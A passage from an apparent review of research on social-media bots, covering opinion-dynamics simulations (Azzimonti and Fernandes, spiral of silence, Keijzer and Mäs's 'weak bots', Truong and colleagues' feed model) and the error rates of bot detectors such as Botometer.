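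Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues trace the surprising result for the debate to posting rates. The typical anti-Trump bot had posted 475 tweets and the typical pro-Trump bot 318. When they gave every user the same posting rate, the bots' effect almost disappeared, with an average of 0.23 without bots and 0.25 with them.

That check raises a larger problem, which is that the estimates depend heavily on how much a frequent poster counts. Without bots, the estimated opinion is 0.58 with actual posting rates and 0.23 with equal ones, a difference more than twice the supposed effect of the bots. Using actual rates assumes that a user who posts a hundred times has a hundred times the influence of one who posts once. If followers skim past the hundredth tweet, the bots' true effect would lie somewhere between the two calculations' estimates, possibly near zero.

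The estimates also depend on how stubbornness is defined. If the definition includes everyone below 0.15 or above 0.85, the estimated shift in the debate network falls from 0.15 to 0.05. In the Gilets Jaunes network, it falls from 0.24 to 0.10 with cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8. The researchers argue, reasonably, that such wide definitions probably include people who could still change their minds. But nobody has observed which users are stubborn, so the data can't be used to determine the right cut-offs.

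They also compared the model's predictions with the opinions in users' tweets. The average predicted and measured opinions were fairly close, and the correlation between them was 0.78 for Brexit and the Gilets Jaunes but only 0.43 for the debate. This is weaker support for the model than it seems, because people tend to follow accounts they already agree with. The model would therefore often predict their opinions correctly even if those accounts had persuaded nobody. The figures for the bots' effect depend on the model being right about influence.

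### Beliefs as running totals of evidence

In the models so far, the truth comes from a source that some people choose to follow. In *Social Media Networks, Fake News, and Polarization* (Azzimonti and Fernandes, 2018), everyone instead receives honest news privately, and people also influence one another.

The question, for example how well masks prevent infection, has a true answer θ between 0 and 1. Each person keeps two running totals, α for evidence that points towards 1 and β for evidence that points towards 0. The person's opinion is α/(α + β). The totals define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible the person finds each value between 0 and 1. Someone with α = 2 and β = 8 has an opinion of 0.2. Someone with α = 20 and β = 80 has the same opinion but is much surer of it.

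In each round, everyone receives a private signal s, which is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. The signals are unbiased, so a person who simply added them up would be following Bayes' rule and would eventually learn θ. But people also read what their friends think, and they combine the two:

new α = (1 − ω)(α + s) + ω × (average α of the accounts they hear from)

new β = (1 − ω)(β + 1 − s) + ω × (average β of the accounts they hear from)

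Azzimonti and Fernandes set the weight ω, which measures the influence of friends, at 0.5. Because nobody reads everything, each link between two people is active in only half of the rounds. Someone who hears from no one in a given round relies only on their private signal.

Economists call this non-Bayesian learning because people adopt a share of their friends' totals without checking whether some of that evidence originally came from themselves. A strict Bayesian would ask how a friend had reached an opinion, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

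Two bots with opposite aims, the L-bot and the R-bot, exploit this habit. They ignore all news. The R-bot adds κ to its α in every round and never changes its β, so its opinion heads towards 1. The L-bot does the reverse, so its opinion heads towards 0. Azzimonti and Fernandes call κ the flooding capacity. In their main simulations it is 25, so a bot produces 25 pieces of false evidence for every honest signal a person receives.

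An R-bot that starts with both totals at 2 has α = 252 and β = 2 after ten rounds. If a newcomer with both totals at 2 hears only from this bot and receives a signal pointing towards 0, the newcomer's α becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 252 = 127, and β becomes 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. The newcomer's opinion rises from 0.5 to 0.98 in one round, although the only honest information pointed towards 0.

Most people in the model recognize bots and ignore them. The rest, whom Azzimonti and Fernandes call bot followers, can't tell a bot from a person, and each follows one of the two bots. But nobody can see where a friend's opinion came from, so people who ignore bots still average their opinions with those of friends who follow one.

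### How honest evidence loses out

Azzimonti and Fernandes prove that without the bots' influence everyone learns θ, if a chain of links runs from each person to every other. Averaging then only spreads honest evidence, and the totals keep growing. Anyone who listens to a bot, however, replaces part of that evidence with the bot's in every round. For a person who hears only from the R-bot and whose signals are evenly split, β settles about half a unit above the bot's own β, however much honest news arrives, while α grows by 25 a round.

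The same thing happens, more slowly, to anyone connected to a bot through a chain of friends. Under the update rule, honest signals eventually stop mattering, and opinions depend only on the network and the bots. This is the same result as in the DeGroot model, even though everyone here has access to the truth.

Vial and Subramanian prove a version of this for a nearly identical model in which all the bots push towards 0. People first learn the truth and later "forget" it. What decides the outcome is the number of rounds multiplied by the density of bots, which is roughly the chance that an account someone listens to is a bot. If that product is c, and η is the weight on friends, the typical opinion in a large random network is

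θ(1 − e^(−cη)) / (cη)

With θ = 0.8 and η = 0.5, the formula gives about 0.76 when c is 0.2, about 0.51 when c is 2, and about 0.08 when c is 20. A campaign ten times as long therefore does as much harm as one with ten times the density of bots. In the formula, each additional bot also moves opinion less than the one before.

### A simulated network of 3,991 people

Real networks are too irregular for exact formulas, so Azzimonti and Fernandes used simulations. They used data on 81,306 Twitter users and the 1.8 million links between them to generate a smaller artificial network with similar properties. It has 3,991 people and 87,134 links, so the average person follows about 22 others. As in the Twitter data, people who follow the same account often follow each other, and some accounts have far more followers than most.

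The researchers made 15 percent of these people, about 600, bot followers. They took the 15 percent from a 2019 Pew Research Center poll, in which that share of respondents said they were only a little confident that they could recognize fake news. They set θ at 0.5, halfway between the two bots' opinions, and spread people's starting opinions evenly from 0 to 1. They ran the model 1,233 times for 1,000 rounds each, changing who the bot followers were and which bot each of them followed.

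They measured the outcome in two ways. Misinformation is the average squared distance between people's opinions and θ. For polarization, they sorted people into seven groups by opinion and added up, over every pair of groups k and l,

(share of people in k)^1.5 × (share in l) × (distance between the groups' average opinions)

The polarization measure is a total rescaled so that its maximum is 1. It is high when people form a few large groups that agree internally but hold beliefs far from each other's. If θ is 0.5 and everyone believes 1, misinformation is 0.25, its highest possible value, and polarization is zero. If half the people are at 0.25 and half at 0.75, misinformation is about 0.06 and polarization is 0.5.

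Without bots, misinformation and polarization would both have gone to zero. With them, misinformation averaged 0.08 and reached as high as 0.23. That average corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28, out of a possible 0.5. This is a lot of misinformation for a society in which 85 percent of people ignore bots entirely. Polarization was much milder, averaging 0.08 and never rising above 0.16.

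### One dominant bot or two equal ones

The average opinion in the 1,233 runs ranged from 0.03 to 0.97, with almost no clustering around the truth. It depended mainly on how the 600 bot followers were divided between the two bots, which Azzimonti and Fernandes chose at random. On average, one bot had 296 more followers than the other. The average opinion stayed close to 0.5 when the bots were evenly matched and moved towards one bot's extreme when that bot had far more followers.

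When almost every chain of influence leads back to the same bot, people hold similar wrong opinions, so misinformation is high and polarization is low. When the bots are equally influential, each pulls its own followers towards its end of the scale, while everyone else hears from both camps and ends up in the middle. The groups stay apart, but their errors cancel out in the average because the truth also happens to lie in the middle, so misinformation is lower.

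A regression on the simulated data supports this. It measures influence with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages and which scores an account higher if its followers are themselves influential. When the gap in PageRank between the two bots was one standard deviation wider, misinformation was 0.87 standard deviations higher and polarization was 0.75 lower. When both bots were more influential, polarization was 0.32 higher and misinformation was 0.22 lower.

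That last figure does not show that bots are beneficial, because it depends on the truth being in the middle. When Azzimonti and Fernandes moved the truth to 0.8, two equal bots still pulled people towards the middle. Misinformation could then exceed 0.5, and having more bots or more bot followers no longer reduced it.

Azzimonti and Fernandes warn that removing the bots on one side only may do harm, because the bot on the other side becomes dominant. This is right if the truth is 0.5. If the truth is 0.8, two equal bots that hold everyone near 0.5 leave a squared error of about 0.09, and removing the L-bot would let opinion drift towards 1, where the squared error is 0.04. To tell whether one-sided removal would help, a platform would have to know the truth, or at least which bot was further from it. Azzimonti and Fernandes think it would probably work better to reduce the number of bot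 followers by teaching people to recognize fake news.

After 1,000 rounds, opinions were close to the truth if bot activity (κ) was 1 or less, and raising κ above 25 made little difference. This fits the idea that flooding mostly affects how quickly false evidence outweighs honest evidence. Ten bots with κ = 5 produced about 20 percent more polarization than two bots with κ = 25, although the total amount of false evidence was the same. Ten accounts take up more of a follower's attention than two, and it is harder for any one of them to dominate.

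### Listening only to similar people

In a further experiment by Azzimonti and Fernandes, each person listened only to accounts whose opinions were within a distance d of their own, with d set to 0.30, 0.15 or 0.10. Misinformation and polarization both fell, and they fell further as d got smaller, although one might expect selective listening to drive people apart.

The rule that people listen only to those with similar opinions screens out the bots almost at once. A bot that starts at 0.5 and adds 25 pieces of evidence per round is at about 0.93 after one round if its totals each began at 2, so anyone with a moderate opinion stops listening to it. People who find nobody similar enough rely on their private signals, which are honest, so their opinions drift towards θ. As their opinions become more similar, they start listening to one another again and sharing evidence that is now mostly honest.

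This works only because the bots cannot adjust their opinions. A bot that stayed slightly to one side of its followers and moved gradually would remain within range, but the model doesn't allow this. The even spread of starting opinions also helps, and Azzimonti and Fernandes acknowledge that the bots might have more influence if many people began at the extremes.

### How much rests on the assumptions

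Trust is fixed in the main simulations. The 600 bot followers never unfollow a bot, however often their own signals contradict it. They never discount repeated messages, and they treat 25 posts from one account as 25 separate pieces of evidence. Both harms shrank in the experiment with similar people, the only one in which trust can change. The main result therefore depends a good deal on gullible people continuing to trust bots for a thousand rounds.

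No one in the model finds or removes bots either, whereas Twitter had suspended more than 70 million bot accounts by mid-2018, as Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues note. The effect of removing bots depends on how people store their beliefs. In the DeGroot example, if the bot disappeared and A gave the spare weight to A's own view, the truthful source would halve the remaining error about every eight rounds. In Azzimonti and Fernandes's model, people hold on to the false evidence. If everyone had collected 1,000 units in favour of 1 and almost none against, and the truth were 0.5, it would take about 2,000 rounds after the bots were gone to bring the average opinion down to 0.75, because honest signals add only half a unit per person per round. In this model, deleting bots late in a campaign would do almost nothing. Real people probably forget more easily, but experiments are needed to measure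 how easily.

The model also gives its bots a larger reach than the typical bot had in the Twitter networks that Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues studied. With an even split, each of the model's two bots has 300 followers in a network of 3,991, or 7.5 percent of the network. In the Twitter networks, the median bot had between 25 and 54 followers among tens of thousands of users. Those networks contained hundreds or thousands of bots, so their combined reach could still be large, but only if they had different followers.

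The last difficulty is that network data don't show people's opinions. Azzimonti and Fernandes point out that researchers have to guess them from indirect signs, and they built an artificial society partly to avoid this. As a result, their calibration to Twitter covers only who follows whom. They acknowledge that they chose ω and the share of active links without data. A poll about people's confidence in spotting fake news is only a rough stand-in for the share who believe bots, because confident people can be wrong. If ω were much smaller, or if κ were close to 1 because people discounted repetition, opinions in the same network with the same 15 percent would stay much closer to the truth over the same period.

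## Silence, similarity and crowded feeds in simulated networks

In the models described so far, people mostly say what they think, listen to whoever they follow and read every message. Real users may keep quiet, ignore people unlike themselves or scroll past most posts. Three agent-based models each add one of these habits, and they differ on which bots do the most harm.

### How a few bots can silence one side

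The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the theory of the spiral of silence in 1974. According to the theory, people fear isolation, so they watch what others say about a controversial issue and go quiet if they seem to be outnumbered. Their silence makes their side look even smaller, so others on that side go quiet too. In the end, nearly everyone who speaks may hold the same view, whether or not most people share it.

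Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, turned this theory into an agent-based model and added bots. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, reused the rules for the simulated humans and described them in full. Each person holds one of two opinions, chosen at random with equal probability, and never changes it. Each also has a willingness to self-censor, fixed at a random number between 0 and 1, and a level of confidence that changes from round to round. People speak when their confidence exceeds their willingness to self-censor, and otherwise stay silent.

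Confidence depends on a person's neighbours in the network. If s of them openly share the person's opinion and o openly oppose it, the person adds

(s − o) / (s + o)

to a running total in each round. The total cannot fall below zero. Silent neighbours don't count, and if all of them are silent the total stays the same. Confidence is then

2 / (1 + e^(−total)) − 1

which is 0 when the total is 0 and approaches 1 as the total grows. The formula that Cabrera and colleagues print lacks the final −1, but without it confidence would never drop below 1 and nobody would ever go silent.

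Suppose someone has a total of 1, which gives a confidence of 0.46, and a willingness to self-censor of 0.4. Ten neighbours are speaking, five on each side, so the total doesn't change and the person keeps speaking. Then a bot joins the other side, and the person's total falls by 1/11, or about 0.09, in every round. After two rounds the total is 0.82, confidence is 0.39, and the person goes silent. Neighbours who share the person's opinion now hear one fewer supporter, which may silence some of them too. Someone equally willing to self-censor but with a starting total of 5 would go silent only after 46 rounds.

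Ross and colleagues placed these simulated people in a network where a few accounts have far more links than the rest. Even without bots, the speakers tended to converge on one opinion, and the most central account determined which opinion won in 60 to 70 percent of cases. Bots keep speaking however outnumbered they are, and in a highly polarized population, bots that made up only 2 to 4 percent of the network were enough to tip the outcome in two out of three cases. The result depended on the bots' positions in the network and on how densely it was linked.

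If opinion is evenly split and there are no bots, each side should win about half the time, by symmetry. Bots whose side wins two times out of three have therefore raised its chances from 50 to about 67 percent. This is a large effect for so few accounts, but the bots are far from controlling the outcome.

It also applies only to issues on which people are closely divided. Cabrera and colleagues simulated 1,000 people without bots and found that the outcome was more sensitive to the initial split of opinion than to any other setting they checked. Once a minority fell below about 30 percent of the population, almost none of its members still spoke. Bots could hardly silence such a minority further, and it would be much harder for bots to swing the outcome in its favor than in an even contest.

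Cabrera and colleagues also divided the network into communities, which the 2019 model lacked. With the overall density of links held constant, a single opinion was less likely to take over when the network had more and smaller communities, or fewer links between them. People in the overall minority could still be the majority in some communities and keep talking. The researchers assigned opinions without regard to community, whereas like-minded people in real networks tend to cluster, which would probably protect minorities further. The 2019 result may therefore overstate how easily bots could silence one side across a whole country.

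The result depends on the assumption that people judge support for their view by counting the accounts around them, and count a bot as one more person. Cabrera and colleagues cite research in which what people saw online only slightly affected their idea of public opinion. If users trust their family and colleagues more than strangers' posts, each bot would count for much less than one neighbour. Researchers still use the theory to study bots, for example in *The Intervention of Social Bots in Online Public Opinion* (Zhang, Liu and He, 2025).

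### Going quiet is not changing one's mind

In the spiral-of-silence model, nobody is persuaded to change their opinion. Suppose 500 people favour a policy and 500 oppose it, and after a bot campaign 480 supporters and 50 opponents are still speaking. More than 90 percent of the speakers now favour the policy, but a secret ballot would still be a tie.

Silence matters for any study that infers opinions from posts. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues, for example, scored Twitter users' opinions from their tweets. Those scores can't show whether a population has changed its mind or half the people have stopped tweeting. Only a private survey of the same people could distinguish the two.

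Silence could still affect beliefs later. Under the averaging rules of the previous section, if one side stopped speaking, the other would gradually win over the undecided. Ross and colleagues do not model this step. Their bots change which opinions seem acceptable to express, and predicting an effect on votes would require a further assumption about how people respond to that change.

### Why a quieter bot can spread a claim further

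In the second model, people do change their beliefs, but only under the influence of people who already resemble them. Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, adapted the political scientist Robert Axelrod's model of how cultures spread. They wanted to explain research findings that real bots seem to have few human contacts and yet put out messages that spread quickly.

In the simulations, 144 people stand in a ring, each linked to the 12 nearest. Each person holds one of three possible positions on each of three questions. One question might be whether the coronavirus came from an animal, a CIA weapons programme or a Canadian laboratory. At each step, someone chosen at random sends one neighbour a message about a question on which the two disagree. The neighbour adopts the sender's position with a probability equal to the share of the three questions on which they already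 agree. This probability is two thirds if they agree on two questions and zero if they agree on none.

One bot joins the network. Its positions never change, and one of them is a claim that nobody else holds at the start, so anyone who later holds it must have got it from the bot, directly or through other people. The bot can influence a contact only if they agree on at least one position. Since people's starting positions are random and nobody else holds the bot's claim, the chance that a given person initially agrees with the bot on nothing is 4/9, or 44 percent. The run ends when every pair of neighbours agrees on everything or on nothing, because no message can then change anyone's mind.

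Suppose the bot's positions are (X, 1, 1), where X is the special claim. A has a link to the bot and holds (2, 1, 3). A's friend B has no link to the bot and holds (2, 2, 3). A agrees with the bot on one question and with B on two.

If the bot messages A constantly, A soon adopts X and then the bot's third position, which leaves A holding (X, 1, 1). A now shares every position with the bot and none with B, so B will never adopt a belief from A again and the claim spreads no further along this path.

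If the bot sends A one successful message and then leaves A alone for a while, A holds (X, 1, 3), which still matches B on the third question. A can now pass X to B, with a one-in-three chance each time A raises it. If B adopts it, B holds (X, 2, 3) and the two friends agree on two questions again. B can then pass the claim to people the bot has never contacted. But B might instead talk A out of the claim, which is one reason a slow campaign takes longer.

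Keijzer and Mäs varied the bot's connectedness (the share of people linked to it) and its activity (the probability that it was the sender at any step), each from 5 to 95 percent. They ran each of the 100 combinations 25 times. The least connected and least active bots spread their claim most widely. In the most detailed regression, the estimated average share of people who ended up holding the bot's claim was about 94 percent when connectedness and activity were both 5 percent, and about 56 percent when both were 95 percent.

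The weak bots succeeded through indirect contacts. With activity at 15 percent, raising the bot's connectedness from its lowest to its highest level increased the share of believers with a link to the bot from 5 to 73 percent and cut the share without one from 79 to 4 percent. These figures seem to be shares of the whole population, since Keijzer and Mäs also report that a better-connected bot persuades a smaller proportion of its own contacts. If so, the total share of believers fell only from 84 to 77 percent.

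More surprisingly, very active bots did worse even among their own contacts. At 95 percent connectedness, raising the bot's activity lowered the figure for direct contacts from 84 to 55 percent. Keijzer and Mäs suggest that when people adopt the claim but nobody around them repeats it, their friends may persuade them to drop it.

### How far the weak-bot result holds

Keijzer and Mäs found that the result held, and if anything the effect was stronger, when people sent each message to all their neighbours at once, as on social media. It also held with 1 to 100 percent of the links randomly rewired, with a grid in place of the ring, and with links that ran in only one direction. Keijzer and Mäs also gave people different numbers of links and compared a bot connected to the most popular people with one connected to the least popular or to a random group.

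The one exception came from that last test. When the bot was linked only to the 12 or so people with the fewest links, a twelfth of the population, it did better by being more active. It was also slightly more effective than when it was linked to the same number of popular people. Keijzer and Mäs think people with few links often belong to small, tight groups that reinforce a new belief.

Even the "weak" bot is fairly active. In a network of 144, a bot that sends 5 percent of all messages is more than seven times as active as the average person. At the other end of the range, the bot sends 95 percent of messages, so people barely talk to each other and, as expected, few claims travel from friend to friend. The additional tests included a bot no more active than an ordinary person and showed the same pattern, so the effect doesn't depend only on these extremes. But the largest difference comes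 from comparing an already active bot with one that sends nearly all the messages.

Two other features of the simulation favour the weak bot. First, the bot has no deadline. The researchers measured beliefs after they had stopped changing, but a slow campaign that eventually wins may be no use to someone trying to influence a vote in three weeks. Second, each person has only three beliefs, so adopting one new claim changes a third of everything A and B have in common. Real friends also share family, work and hundreds of other opinions, so one false story would seldom make them strangers. The mechanism seems more plausible for a conspiracy theory that changes someone's whole outlook than for a single rumour about a candidate.

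Keijzer and Mäs call the effect a largely untested hypothesis. They acknowledge that the results could change if people sometimes altered their beliefs at random, considered several neighbours at once, or had contacts across a larger network. Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause found the same effect in an earlier model with opinions on a continuous scale. This is useful support, but people in their model also ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. Azzimonti and Fernandes's bots lost their audience under a similar rule.

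The mechanism can also work when the claim is true. Hegselmann and Krause point out that scientists who converge on the truth too quickly may end up with opinions too far from most other people's to persuade them.

### A feed with room for fifteen posts

Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) study how a bot's post gets noticed among all the others, which neither silence nor similarity explains. In *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, they use a model they built at Indiana University to measure what appears in people's feeds. The simulated users have no beliefs. The bots stand for any account that someone controls to spread bad content, including accounts run by hand.

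Each user's feed holds the 15 most recent posts from the accounts that the user follows. When a user becomes active, there is an even chance that the user writes something new or reshares a post from the feed. Either way, the post goes into the feeds of the user's followers and pushes older ones out. The probability of resharing a particular post is

(appeal × engagement × recency) / (the sum of the same product over every post in the feed)

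Engagement is the number of times that accounts the user follows have shared the post. Recency falls as the post ages.

Each post has a quality and an appeal, both numbers between 0 and 1. Quality stands for properties such as accuracy or originality, and users cannot see it. Appeal stands for what makes people want to share the post. For ordinary users' posts, Truong and colleagues draw the two numbers independently, from distributions that average about 0.9 for quality and about 0.17 for appeal. Posts from bots always have a quality of 0. The bots follow one another and reshare one another's posts, but never reshare posts from ordinary users.

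Truong and colleagues' main measure is relative quality, the average quality of posts in ordinary users' feeds divided by what it would be without bots. Ordinary posts average 0.9 in quality no matter which ones spread, because appeal and quality are unrelated, and bots' posts count as zero. A relative quality of 60 percent therefore means that about 40 percent of the posts in the average feed originated with bots.

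### Infiltration, deception and flooding

In this model, the bots' operator can use three tactics. Infiltration is the probability that a given user follows a given bot. Deception is the probability that a bot's post has the maximum appeal of 1. Flooding multiplies the engagement of the bots' posts, as if each bot had shared the same post many times.

Suppose a user's feed contains 14 ordinary posts of average appeal and one post from a bot, all equally recent and each shared once. If the bot's post also has average appeal, the user has about a 7 percent chance of choosing it to reshare. If it has maximum appeal, the chance is 30 percent. If it has average appeal but 64 shares, the chance is 82 percent.

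Truong and colleagues ran the model on a real follower network of 10,006 Twitter accounts from June 2017, with about 500 bots added. The average user followed about 180 ordinary accounts. Infiltration did the most damage, as these results show:

| Infiltration | Other tactics | Relative quality of feeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | less than 50% |
| 1% | maximum flooding (64 times) | less than 70% |
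| 1% | maximum deception | about 70% |
| 10% | maximum flooding or maximum deception | 40% |
| 10% | both at maximum | 30% |

Combining flooding and deception at 1 percent infiltration was only slightly worse than using either alone.

Infiltration is the probability that a given user follows a given bot. With 500 bots, an infiltration of 1 percent means that the average user follows five bots and more than 99 percent of users follow at least one. At 10 percent, the average user follows 50 bots, more than a fifth of all the accounts they follow. If people chose posts to reshare at random, bots would supply about 36 percent of the average feed, including posts that reached it through other people. In the simulations they supplied more than half, probably because bots share one another's posts and so raise their engagement.

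Flooding and deception have less effect because they only help a post that is already in the feed. At 1 percent infiltration, bots are fewer than 3 percent of the accounts a user follows, and if everyone posted equally often, about two feeds in three would contain nothing directly from a bot. Flooding also takes up no extra room in this model, since a feed lists each post once however often someone shares it. A bot that posted 64 different messages would crowd out far more posts, but Truong and colleagues did not test this.

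The ranking of tactics also depends on how intensively each one is used. An infiltration of 10 percent requires each bot to persuade about 1,000 of the 10,006 users to follow it, but the typical bot that Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues found on Twitter had only a few dozen followers. Truong and colleagues point out that adding more bots has the same effect on quality as giving each bot more followers, so an operator with many unpopular accounts could do the same damage. The model doesn't include the difficulty of each tactic, so it can't show whether 500,000 new follows are harder to get than 64 times as many shares.

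Truong and colleagues also shuffled the network's links to remove either the popular accounts or the clusters of users who follow one another. Clusters made little difference, but popular accounts left the network more vulnerable to bots. In this network, accounts with many followers usually follow many others too. Good posts therefore collect in the same busy feeds, where they compete with each other and soon disappear, while bots' posts spread evenly across all users.

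The model also tracks how many users see a post without resharing it, which outside researchers can rarely observe. Exposures outnumbered reshares by roughly ten to one, but they grew more slowly. When a post had ten times as many reshares, about six times as many users saw it if it came from a bot, and between three and four times as many if it was an ordinary post. Share counts would therefore exaggerate the reach of the biggest posts relative to smaller ones.

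### The 1 percent threshold in the early version

*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) used an earlier version of the model and found that quality fell abruptly once infiltration passed about 1 percent. Above that level, quality was so low that making the bots' posts more deceptive hardly mattered. Truong and colleagues report no such threshold in the 2024 version.

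The settings of the two versions may explain why. Lou and colleagues used an artificial network of 10,000 people in which each person followed three others, and added 1,000 bots. The average person therefore followed three humans and ten bots at 1 percent infiltration, but only one bot at 0.1 percent. The sharp fall came roughly where bots began to outnumber the people in each user's feed, and a real user who follows 180 accounts would reach that point only at much higher infiltration. The threshold was probably a product of the small number of human contacts, so quoting it as a danger level for actual platforms would be a mistake.

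Other changes made the model more realistic. In the early version, users reshared posts based only on attractiveness, and an ordinary post's attractiveness equaled its quality. The final version separates quality from attractiveness, accounts for engagement and recency, and adds flooding. It also halves the number of bots relative to people. Infiltration remained the most damaging tactic despite these changes, so there is more reason to believe that finding than the threshold.

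The final version has limits too. The researchers selected accounts that had shared at least ten links to news sources, including at least one to a low-quality source, and then kept the most densely connected of them. These people are probably more exposed to manipulation than ordinary users. The model also leaves out recommended posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow, although platforms increasingly rely on them. Such recommendations might let a bot reach people without persuading anyone to follow it, which could make infiltration somewhat less important.

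### Popular accounts as targets

Truong and colleagues made some users more likely than others to follow bots while keeping the average number of followers per bot the same. Targeting popular users damaged the average feed less than choosing followers at random, even though popular users can pass posts on to large audiences. Targeting users who often shared misinformation, only liberals, or only conservatives also did less damage than choosing followers at random.

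A simulated feed has only 15 places, so once bots' posts fill a popular user's feed, another bot can only replace one bad post with another. Less popular users follow fewer bots and see mostly ordinary posts. When bots target one political side, their posts circulate and become stale there and seldom reach the other side.

Targeting does less damage on average, but the targeted people are worse off. It could still be the better strategy for an operator who wants to reach undecided voters in one state and does not care about the quality of feeds elsewhere. The simulations do not rule this out.

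The effect also requires many bots. Truong and colleagues saw significant differences between targets only when infiltration was high, and used 10 percent for the comparison. In the early version, targeting popular accounts was slightly more harmful than random targeting below 1 percent infiltration and less harmful above it. With few bots, no feed is full yet, so a popular user's larger audience still gives the bots some advantage.

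### Where the models disagree

Truong and colleagues count what reaches people's feeds, and in their feed model more followers always help the bots. Keijzer and Mäs instead count who ends up holding a belief, and find that a bot with many contacts can do worse than one with few. Although these results seem to conflict, both could be right about the same campaign. Bots with many followers might fill half of everyone's feed with a conspiracy theory, but the people who came to believe it might become so unlike their friends that it spread no further.

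The models also differ on whether sharing depends on similarity. In the feed model, users judge a post by its appeal, engagement and recency, regardless of who sent it. In the model with three beliefs, sharing depends entirely on the relationship between sender and receiver. If Truong and colleagues are right, platforms should challenge accounts that post at very high rates and make it harder for bots to gain followers. If Keijzer and Mäs are right, these measures would remove the least effective bots and leave the quiet ones, which are also the hardest to detect.

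The models disagree less about popular users than they appear to. In the spiral-of-silence model, the most central account usually determines the outcome, so a bot in a central position has a large effect. Vial and Subramanian, in the previous section, also recommend targeting users with many followers, but only if those users follow few accounts. Popular accounts in the feed model's Twitter data usually follow many others, which makes them poor targets by that rule too. In the weak-bot simulations, popular contacts gave a bot little advantage, and sometimes none. A bot that can gain only one follower would do well to choose a popular person who reads few accounts, while a bot that can gain thousands should spread them out.

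Data from real platforms could settle some of this. The weak-bot result predicts that people who adopt a claim from a very active bot will lose influence over their friends, and that the claim will reach fewer of the friends' friends than if a quieter bot had introduced it. To test this, researchers would need to ask followers of bots, and people two or three steps away from them, about the same claim several times over several months. Keijzer and Mäs recommend studying how human users share bots' content with each other. Studying only the bots' direct followers would miss most of the predicted effect, which occurs among other people.

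The essential data for the feed model are records of the posts that appeared on each user's screen, which only the platforms have. When a platform removes a group of bots, these records would show whether ordinary posts or other low-quality posts fill the empty places. If the platform removed the bots in random order, researchers could also compare users who had already lost the bots they followed with users who had not. This would avoid the ethical problem of exposing anyone to false posts for an experiment.

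Researchers could test for a spiral of silence with a simpler comparison. They could privately ask a sample of users for their opinions on an issue before and after a bot campaign, and compare the answers with what the same users post. If one side posted less while private opinions stayed the same, the bots would have affected public discussion without changing users' opinions.

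## How bots are detected, and how often detection is wrong

Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues had to use an algorithm to list which Twitter accounts were bots before they could estimate the bots' effect. Most studies of real bots depend on such a list, since operators don't disclose which accounts they run. If the list is wrong, so are the counts of bots, the descriptions of what they post and the estimates of whom they influence.

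### How a classifier scores an account

Botometer, which a group at Indiana University released in 2014 as BotOrNot, is the detection tool researchers have used most. It is a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort things into categories. Its developers start with Twitter accounts already labelled as human or bot. Some labels come from people who read the accounts and judged them. Others come from how researchers found the accounts, for instance by buying fake followers or by setting up bait accounts and recording who approached them.

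The program then measures properties of each account, called features. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) used more than a thousand. Profile features include the account's age, timing features include how often it tweets, and content features include the parts of speech and sentiment of its tweets. Network features include how many followers its contacts typically have.

Botometer combines the features in a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the account tweets more than a certain number of times a day, and ends with a vote for bot or human. In the early versions the score was the share of trees that voted for bot, so 70 votes out of 100 gave a score of 0.7. The developers found that users very often misread this as meaning that 70 percent of such accounts were automated (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023,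 *Social Bots*). The website now shows scores from 0 to 5 to discourage the mistake.

To count bots, a researcher must also choose a cut-off score and treat every account above it as a bot. Published studies have used 0.43, 0.5 and 0.76. An account with a score of 0.6 would count as a bot in two of those studies and as a person in the third.

### Why most flagged accounts may be people

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and that a tool catches 90 percent of bots and wrongly flags 10 percent of people. It flags 45 bots and 95 of the 950 people, so only 32 percent of the 140 flagged accounts are bots. A researcher who treated every flagged account as a bot would report that 14 percent of the accounts were bots, when the true share is 5 percent. The tool is wrong about 10 percent of each group, but most of the accounts it flags are people because there are nineteen times as many people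 as bots.

The same tool gives very different results as the true share of bots changes:

| True share of bots | Apparent share | Flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 15% | 22% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |

Developers often test bot-detection tools on data with similar numbers of bots and people, where the errors cancel out and nearly every account flagged as a bot is one. Bots are probably much rarer on real platforms.

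A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the count:

true share = (apparent share − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of people wrongly flagged as bots. Suppose a detector flags 14 percent of accounts, catches 90 percent of bots and has a false-positive rate of 10 percent. The true share of bots is then (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5 percent. When bots are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate changes this estimate a lot. Assuming a rate of 8 percent gives a bot share of 7.3 percent, and assuming 12 percent gives only 2.6 percent.

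Botometer's developers later added a second score that allows for the rarity of bots. It uses Bayes' rule, like the voters in Brody and Meier's model, and assumes that 15 percent of accounts are bots. If an account's features are four times as common among bots as among people, the chance that it is a bot is 80 percent when half of all accounts are bots, 41 percent when 15 percent are, and 17 percent when 5 percent are. The score therefore depends on the assumed share of bots, which is often what the researcher wants to find out. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, call this reasoning circular. They add that the 15 percent figure came from an earlier version of Botometer, and that nobody had checked those results by hand.

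### Tests on politicians and declared bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected daily Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. The accounts belonged to members of the US Congress and the German parliament, bots that mostly identified themselves as bots, and people and bots that Botometer's developers had labelled. A human reader could easily have told whether most of them were people or bots.

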